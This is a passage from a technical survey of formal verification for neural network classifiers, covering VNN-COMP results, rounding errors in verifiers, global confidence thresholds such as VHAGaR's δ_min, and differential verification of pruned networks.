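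For strong robustness, the replacement has to assume that all rival classes have equal logits. With ten classes, the original class then needs a logit lead of more than 1.350 to guarantee confidence above 30%. An image with a smaller lead could still have a confidence of up to 79%. The verifier can therefore fail to prove a true claim, but any proof it finds is valid.

The result is a list of linear conditions joined by "and" and "or". Most verifiers work well when the conditions are joined only by "and" or only by "or", but not when the two are mixed. Afzal and colleagues therefore add layers that reduce the whole condition to one number. For example, "P ≤ 0 and Q ≤ 0" is equivalent to ReLU(P) + ReLU(Q) ≤ 0. For a mixture, they subtract the result of each group from a constant before passing it on, because a low value means "true" after an "and" but "false" after an "or". The number of added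 units grows in proportion to the length of the condition. The encoding is slightly approximate. At the setting they used, a counterexample could miss one of the linear conditions by up to 0.0002, though they saw no such errors in their experiments.

They report tests on 8,870 benchmarks, but these seem to reuse a much smaller collection, since the datasets they list contain only 458 combinations of a network and a property, which they checked under many conditions and thresholds. The networks range from one with 512 ReLU units to VGG16, which has 138 million parameters.

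The baseline was Marabou, a verifier that accepts complicated conditions directly. On handwritten digits, Marabou did better with the added layers than with the direct encoding, and α,β-CROWN with the added layers did better still. The comparison within Marabou is the fairer test of the encoding, because the comparison with α,β-CROWN also changes the verifier. Marabou ran out of memory on many of the larger problems, so there was no baseline for those.

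For VGG16, standard robustness gave six proofs, one counterexample and 11 timeouts on 18 problems. Raising the relaxed threshold to 90% replaced the counterexample with a proof, but the 11 timeouts remained at every threshold.

More complicated conditions also made proofs harder to find. One condition, top-k-relaxed robustness, accepts an image if either its top class or its set of top two classes stays the same. On small colour photographs, the share of proofs fell from 72.13% for standard robustness to 51.48% for this weaker condition, while timeouts rose from 13.44% to 39.34%. Every image that is robust in the standard sense also meets the weaker condition, so it would be better to try the standard proof first.

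For traffic signs, the confidence threshold made no difference. The networks classified every original image with 100% confidence. Even when a class change counted only if the new confidence was at least 98%, 42 of the 45 problems had counterexamples and the other three timed out. In one case, a small perturbation changed the classification from an 80 km/h speed limit to 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence.

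### What current verifiers can prove

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The competition's 2026 report, by Ladner and colleagues, lists 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner was again a linear-bound method with branch and bound, α,β-CROWN. The table gives its results for the main track and for some of the image problems in that track.

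| Problems | Total | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Unsolved or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole main track | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |
| VGG16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Networks trained for certification | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

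The organisers of each set choose the problems, so these figures aren't certified accuracies. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, they removed images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify. In the VGG16 set, some problems allow changes to only a single pixel, so proving all 18 doesn't show that such a large network is robust to ordinary perturbations. Afzal and colleagues also took their VGG16 problems from the competition but found a counterexample to one, so the two sets of results don't fully agree.

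The transformers are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of test images correctly. Even with a perturbation of 1/255, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the problems unsolved.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems and won that set. The competition accepts a claim of safety unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The set's organisers had removed almost every image on which a strong attack could succeed, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other sets for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, so its perfect score is weak evidence that its proofs are correct.

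Simple methods already solve many problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs a gradient attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splitting. It solved 1,551 problems in the main track, about half as many as the winner. On the networks trained for certification, it found all 11 counterexamples that the winner found but produced no proofs.

Most of the tools received at least one penalty, including α,β-CROWN, which had one. Some test sets are designed to catch such errors. SAT ReLU encodes logic puzzles with known answers, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

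### Rounding errors

The rounding errors described earlier can reduce a proved margin to zero. Suppose the last layers of the two-input network add 2^24 to the margin of 0.3 and then subtract it. In single precision, the numbers just above 2^24 are 2 apart, so 2^24 + 0.3 rounds to 2^24. The deployed network then returns a margin of 0, and the two classes tie.

Published attacks on verifiers exploit rounding in two main ways. Some insert large numbers that cancel in exact arithmetic, as in this example. Others search near the edge of a certified region for an image whose margin is so small that rounding reverses its sign.

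The competition has faced the same problem when checking counterexamples. Earlier editions allowed small violations of a problem's constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output satisfies them only to within 10^−4, the tool gets its points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to the boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

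The remedy is to require more than a positive margin. If rounding can change each deployed logit by at most e, it can reduce the margin by at most 2e. If the verifier's own rounding can make its lower bound too high by at most v, the proof carries over to the deployed network when

reported lower bound > 2e + v

In the example with 2^24, rounding can change the margin by as much as 1, so a proved margin of 0.3 isn't enough, and a fixed allowance such as 10^−4 would be too small. The error bound must account for the particular network, including the order of its operations and the precision of its arithmetic. A verifier can account for its own rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, offers bounds that remain sound under floating-point arithmetic, but only when it runs on a CPU, not a GPU.

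## Confidence thresholds that hold for every input

The verifiers in the last section prove that one neighbourhood is safe and must be run again for each new image. Wicker and colleagues wanted ℓ to be a single number for the whole network, but ℓ is zero for continuous networks. A more useful single number is the margin above which no allowed perturbation can change the class of any input.

### The highest margin at which the class can still change

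*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) defines a confidence threshold for one class c and one kind of perturbation, such as any change of up to 0.1 in the L∞ norm. A network is δ-globally robust for c if every input it assigns to c with a margin of at least δ stays in c under every allowed perturbation. The minimal robust confidence, δ_min, is the smallest δ for which this holds.

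For the toy classifier and perturbations of up to 0.1, only inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 can reach the class boundary. Within this range, the margin is highest at the two ends, where it is 0.197, so any input with a margin above 0.197 is safe. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure margins in logits, which makes the threshold 0.4. Because a perturbation can produce a tie for an input of exactly 0.4, and they count a tie as a class change, they raise the threshold by the smallest step that the computer can represent.

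Both ℓ and δ_min are defined over pairs of inputs in different classes. ℓ is the smallest confidence gap of any such pair, and it is zero because pairs just on either side of the boundary have gaps close to zero. δ_min is the largest margin of the first input in any pair connected by an allowed perturbation. Because it is a maximum, the pairs with tiny gaps don't affect it.

A useful threshold requires a limit on the perturbation. For the toy classifier, the threshold rises from 0.020 for a perturbation of 0.01 to 0.462 for one of 0.25. For a perturbation of 0.5, it reaches 0.762, the highest margin of any input, so no margin can guarantee that the class stays the same.

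Once we know δ_min, we can certify an input with a single run of the network. The GloRo networks described earlier use a similar threshold, ε · K, calculated from a Lipschitz constant. That threshold is never too low, but it can be far above δ_min if K is loose. δ_min could also replace the Lipschitz constants in a grid search. If we know δ_min for L∞ perturbations of size τ/2, then every grid input with a margin above δ_min is a misclassification aggregator with respect to τ/2.

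A classifier in use may receive an image that someone has already perturbed. For L∞ perturbations, the guarantee still applies, because the original image is within the same distance of the received one. If the received image's margin is above the threshold for its class, the classifier assigns both images to that class. If the perturbation blacks out part of the image, a high margin on the received image does not guarantee that the original has the same class, because the original is not a blacked-out version of the received image.

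Some class changes matter less than others. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give the example of a user who can accept a network mistaking a dog for a cat, but not for a truck. They therefore also define a targeted threshold, the smallest δ such that no perturbation can change an input's class from c to a chosen class t if its margin is at least δ. The untargeted threshold is the largest of the targeted thresholds.

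### Two copies of one network

The definition of δ_min makes a claim about every input and every perturbation, which optimisation software can't handle directly. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen turn the problem round and look for the highest margin of any input that has an adversarial example. This requires two copies of the network, one for the original input x and one for the perturbed input x′. For the toy classifier, the problem is to maximise the logit margin

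2 − 4x

subject to

2 − 4x′ ≤ 0 and |x′ − x| ≤ 0.1

The first condition makes x′ at least 0.5. The second then makes x at least 0.4, so the largest possible margin is 0.4. If we bounded the two copies separately, without the condition that links them, x could be 0 and the answer would be 2.

For a ReLU network, each copy uses the mixed-integer encoding from the previous section, with an on-off variable for each unstable unit. Two copies have twice as many of these variables, so u unstable units in each copy can produce up to 2^(2u) combinations instead of 2^u. More units are also likely to be unstable, because x can be any image, not only one close to a given photograph.

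### How VHAGaR narrows the search

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built VHAGaR, a tool that passes this problem to a commercial solver. The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the threshold and can stop at any time. The lower bound is the margin of an actual input that has an adversarial example. The upper bound is a valid threshold but may be higher than necessary. VHAGaR speeds up the search in two ways.

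VHAGaR's first technique is to find relations between the two copies of the network. If the perturbation turns one pixel black, all the other pixels stay the same. Any first-layer unit that doesn't use the black pixel therefore has the same value in both copies, which can share one on-off variable for that unit. If a unit uses the pixel with a positive weight, its value can only fall, so it can't be off in the original copy and on in the perturbed one. VHAGaR carries these relations forward from layer to layer. When the signs of the weights don't determine which copy of a unit has the larger value, it can solve a smaller optimisation problem to find out.

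The second technique is an attack that searches for the most confidently classified image that a perturbation can still push into another class. It therefore changes the image as well as the perturbation, unlike an ordinary attack. It starts from up to 10,000 images, including random noise, chosen to cover a wide range of margins. It then follows the gradient to raise the margin of each original while keeping its perturbed copy misclassified. The highest margin it finds becomes a lower bound, so the solver can discard every combination that can't exceed it. The attack also records which units are on or off in more than 95% of its successful examples and passes these settings to the solver as hints. Bad hints can slow the solver but can't make its bounds wrong.

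In one set of tests, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared the full tool with versions that lacked these techniques. With a 3-by-3 black square near the centre of a digit, the full tool found the threshold in 0.9 minutes. It took just as long without the attack, but when the relations between the copies were also removed, it ran for the full three hours and still left a wide gap. Across all these tests, the full tool was 78.6 times as fast as the plain encoding but only 1.7 times as fast as the version without the attack, so most of the speedup came from the relations.

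### What the thresholds look like in practice

The main experiments used networks with 20 to 2,077 units. The table gives some of the results as percentages of the highest margin that the network can give the class on any input. These results are averages over pairs of an original class and a target class, so the untargeted thresholds would be at least as high. The fifth column gives, on the same scale, the highest margin of any image in the dataset.

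| Data | Units | Perturbation | Bounds on the threshold | Most confident dataset image | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (trained to resist attacks) | 100 | L∞ of 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% | 3.9 |
| Digits | 550 | L∞ of 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 180 |
| Digits | 2,077 | L∞ of 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 4.9 |
| Digits | 2,077 | 5-by-5 black square in a corner | 2% | 42% | 1.8 |
| Digits | 2,077 | Rotation by 10° | 79% | 42% | 1.6 |
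| Clothing | 550 | L∞ of 0.05 | 30–59% | 46% | 178 |
| Colour photographs | 664 | Any change to a patch of up to 9 by 9 pixels near the centre | 51–62% | 43% | 63 |

With an L∞ perturbation of 0.05, VHAGaR analysed the largest network (2,077 units) in five minutes but ran out of time on a network with 550 units.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report an average gap of 1.9 between VHAGaR's lower and upper bounds, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, which they extended with binary search. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because all of Marabou's upper bounds in their tables are above 100%, and no input can have a margin that high. Capping these bounds at 100% would make Marabou's gaps much smaller, though still far larger than VHAGaR's.

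Two sampling methods, each tested with 70,000 inputs, were about 116 times as fast as VHAGaR, but they can only give lower bounds on the threshold. For the largest network and an L∞ perturbation of 0.05, sampling the dataset gave 12%, less than half the true value of 25%. Anyone who used 12% as a threshold would wrongly treat some fragile inputs as safe.

The targeted thresholds show which mistakes are easiest to cause. When a 5-by-5 black square covered pixels near the centre, the 550-unit network needed a logit margin of 2 to rule out a change from 5 to 4, and 13 to rule out a change from 5 to 0. In another test, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen divided the image into 4-by-4 squares and calculated a threshold for arbitrary changes to each. The network was most vulnerable near the centre, where the digit is, but changes to the background could also cause misclassification.

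### Thresholds on softmax confidence

Users usually see a confidence, not a logit margin. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold κ on the softmax confidence of the top class. Its property holds if every input x with confidence above κ has the same class as every input x′ sufficiently close to it. For the toy classifier and a perturbation of 0.1, the smallest κ for which this holds is 0.599, the confidence at x = 0.4.

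This is called a two-safety property because a counterexample consists of two runs of the network. Athavale and colleagues also copy the network and link the two inputs, but they use Marabou to look for a counterexample. Marabou can't represent softmax exactly, so they replace it in two steps.

1. They bound the top confidence with the formulas given in the last section, which use only the winner's lead over the runner-up. (The paper prints the lower bound with a plus sign before ln(n − 1), but its own error calculation needs a minus.)
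2. The bounds still contain a curve, so they replace it with 35 straight segments that are accurate to within 0.005.

The main error comes from the first step. For n classes, the two bounds differ by at most

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

This is zero for two classes and about 0.171 for three. To certify a three-class network at a confidence of 0.9, we therefore have to run the analysis at about 0.729. If it finds no counterexample, the network is safe at confidences above 0.9.

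For five classes the error is 0.333, and for ten it is exactly 0.5. The soundness proof also requires the approximate confidence to be above 1/2. A ten-class network would therefore need a threshold above 1, so the method can't certify an ordinary digit classifier. Athavale and colleagues say they can handle only two to five outputs.

#### Credit, income and law-school data

They tested networks with up to 50 units on four sets of records about people. One network sorts loan applicants in a German dataset into good and bad credit risks with 71% accuracy. They used binary search, starting at 0.5, to find its threshold to the nearest 0.05. The search took 45 seconds and gave 0.75.

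This number is hard to interpret without knowing how often the network's confidence exceeds 0.75. For example, at a temperature of 10, the toy classifier's confidence never exceeds 0.55, so a threshold of 0.75 holds for any perturbation. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can pass trivially. They argue that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and leave the problem to research on calibration, which tries to make a network's confidence match how often it is right.

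The networks for income and law-school data passed at confidences above 0.5, which includes every input except ties because both networks have two classes. If they are robust at a threshold of 0.5, then by the halving argument their class can change only when a categorical attribute changes, never along a continuous path. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because such a network would leave much of the information in its numeric inputs unused.

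The same property can express fairness if we require the two inputs to differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and to be close in everything else. Athavale and colleagues tested this on a three-class network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. They found a pair that differed in ethnicity and received different classes even with the threshold at 0.99. Marabou took almost three hours to prove that no such pair exists at 0.999.

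Because of the softmax error, the true confidence in the counterexample could have been as low as 0.828, but running the network on it gave 0.969. The network is therefore fair at confidence thresholds above 0.999 and unfair at thresholds below 0.969. The analysis doesn't settle whether it is fair at thresholds in between.

### Comparing two different networks

The two copies can differ. Engineers often shrink a network to fit on a small device by removing weights (pruning), storing the weights with fewer digits (quantisation) or training a smaller network to imitate the original (distillation). They want to know whether the smaller network still assigns inputs to the same classes.

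#### Relative safety margins

Baninajjar, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Relative Safety Margins for Neural Network Twins*, compare two networks with the same inputs and classes. They define a safety margin as the ratio of two classes' confidences, and the relative safety margin as the first network's ratio divided by the second's. The logarithm of the relative margin is

(first network's logit lead) − (second network's logit lead)

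If this is positive for the correct class against every rival throughout a neighbourhood, the first network is right wherever the second one is.

The calculation must give both networks the same input. Suppose a smaller version of the toy classifier has logits 0.9 times as large. For x from 0.1 to 0.4, the original's lead ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 and the smaller version's from 0.36 to 1.44. Bounding the two leads separately shows only that the original's lead minus the smaller version's is at least 0.4 − 1.44 = −1.04. When both receive the same x, the difference is 0.2 − 0.4x, which is at least 0.04 on this region. Baninajjar and colleagues therefore optimise over both networks together, using linear relaxations of the ReLU units, so the resulting bounds are sound but not exact.

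The original networks for digits and colour photographs had seven layers of 200 units. The experiments used the correctly classified images among the first 100 test images, with L∞ perturbations of 0.001 and 0.01. They also included small medical networks that detect epileptic seizures and irregular heartbeats, since a wearable monitor might need a compact version of such a network.

On the digits, as they pruned more of the network, they could prove on more images that the original had the larger margin. They give two possible reasons. Lightly pruned networks may be so similar to the original that neither has the larger margin throughout a neighbourhood. Heavily pruned networks also have more zero weights, which makes the bounds tighter.

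They conclude that shrinking a network typically reduces the quality of its decisions, contrary to earlier studies that found no loss of robustness. But a smaller margin doesn't always mean a less robust network. The smaller toy classifier is equivalent to the original at a slightly higher temperature, so its true safe radii are the same. Pruning and distillation can both change the scale of the logits, which could account for part of the measured decline.

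#### Equivalence above a confidence threshold

Baninajjar and colleagues' guarantees cover only small neighbourhoods of given images. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) wanted to compare networks over much larger regions. They could not require the two networks' classes to match everywhere, because pruning almost always moves the class boundary a little. Their condition, δ-Top-1 equivalence, requires the second network to return the same class as the first only where the first is at least δ confident, and δ must be at least 1/2.

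Suppose a second version of the toy classifier has a logit margin of 2.2 − 4x, so its boundary is at 0.55. The two versions disagree between 0.5 and 0.55. The original returns B in that interval with a confidence of at most 0.550, so the two are equivalent at any threshold above 0.550. The reasoning resembles that for δ_min, except that a confident input must keep its class when the network changes.

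Their tool, VeryDiff, represents sets of values with zonotopes. It keeps one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between them. Suppose corresponding units have values y₁ and y₂ and weights w₁ and w₂. Then

w₁y₁ − w₂y₂ = w₁(y₁ − y₂) + (w₁ − w₂)y₂

When the networks are similar, both terms on the right are small. For example, suppose both units have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 10, and the weights are 2 and 1.9. The formula gives a range of 0 to 1 for the difference, whereas bounding the two products separately gives a range of −19 to 20.

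Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference between two networks' outputs doesn't help to prove that they predict the same class for every input. If the first network's top class is barely ahead, even a tiny difference can change which class comes first. A confidence threshold excludes these inputs. At a threshold of 0.9, the top class's logit exceeds that of every other class by at least the 2.197 calculated earlier, so the second network must predict the same class if each of these gaps differs by less than 2.197 between the networks.

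Replacing the confidence with a logit lead is also simpler than using Athavale and colleagues' 35 segments, and Teuber and colleagues prove that it is always more precise. With three classes and a threshold of 0.9, it can include inputs with a confidence as low as 0.818, an error of up to 0.082, compared with 0.171 for the segments. With ten classes, the errors are 0.4 for the logit lead and 0.5 for the segments.

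VeryDiff certified 327% more confidence-based queries than α,β-CROWN in one set of tests. On pruned networks that classify jets of particles for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, its median speedup was more than 300-fold. If VeryDiff can't prove a property, it cuts the input region in half and tries again, but this isn't guaranteed to produce an answer eventually. Teuber and colleagues prove that finding a violation of their condition is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast in every case.

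### Should meaningless images count?

Almost every possible image is noise that no camera would produce. A threshold that holds for every input has to cover these images too, and ReLU networks can assign very high confidence to images unlike any in their training data. If a network classifies even one noise image with high confidence, but a small perturbation changes its class, that image can raise δ_min for every real photograph.

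Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept that their definition includes meaningless noise. They say that restricting it to meaningful images is possible in theory but would require a formal description of such images, which generally doesn't exist. They therefore treat the set of all confident inputs as an overestimate of the set of meaningful ones. This argument soundly supports the threshold's validity, since anything true of all images is true of photographs, but it doesn't show that the threshold is low enough to be useful.

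On average, VHAGaR's upper bound was 0.9 times the margin of the most confident image in the dataset, or 0.69 times without rotations and translations. Most images have lower margins, so many probably fall below the threshold. Many real digits exceed the threshold for a black square in the corner, but typically none do for a 10° rotation.

Even a 1° rotation gave the largest network a threshold of about 60%. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call such results counterintuitive, because people can hardly see the change. The thresholds may be this high because they must hold for meaningless images as well as photographs of digits. Moving a fine checkerboard pattern by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, while the same movement barely changes a photograph of a digit.

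Checking only small neighbourhoods of real images provides no guarantee for new images. Teuber and colleagues add that small neighbourhoods around data points are not necessarily a meaningful specification. As a compromise, they choose a large box, such as all inputs within a set number of standard deviations of the average, and require agreement only where the first network is confident. The box excludes extreme values but still contains a lot of noise.

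A better description of realistic images would help δ_min more than it helped ℓ, because restricting the domain for ℓ also excluded some perturbed inputs. With δ_min, we can restrict only the original input x and let x′ be any allowed perturbation of it. If the toy classifier's original inputs always lie between 0 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 1, a perturbation of 0.1 can never change the class, so no minimum margin is needed. The guarantee still covers perturbed inputs such as 0.35 that lie outside both ranges.
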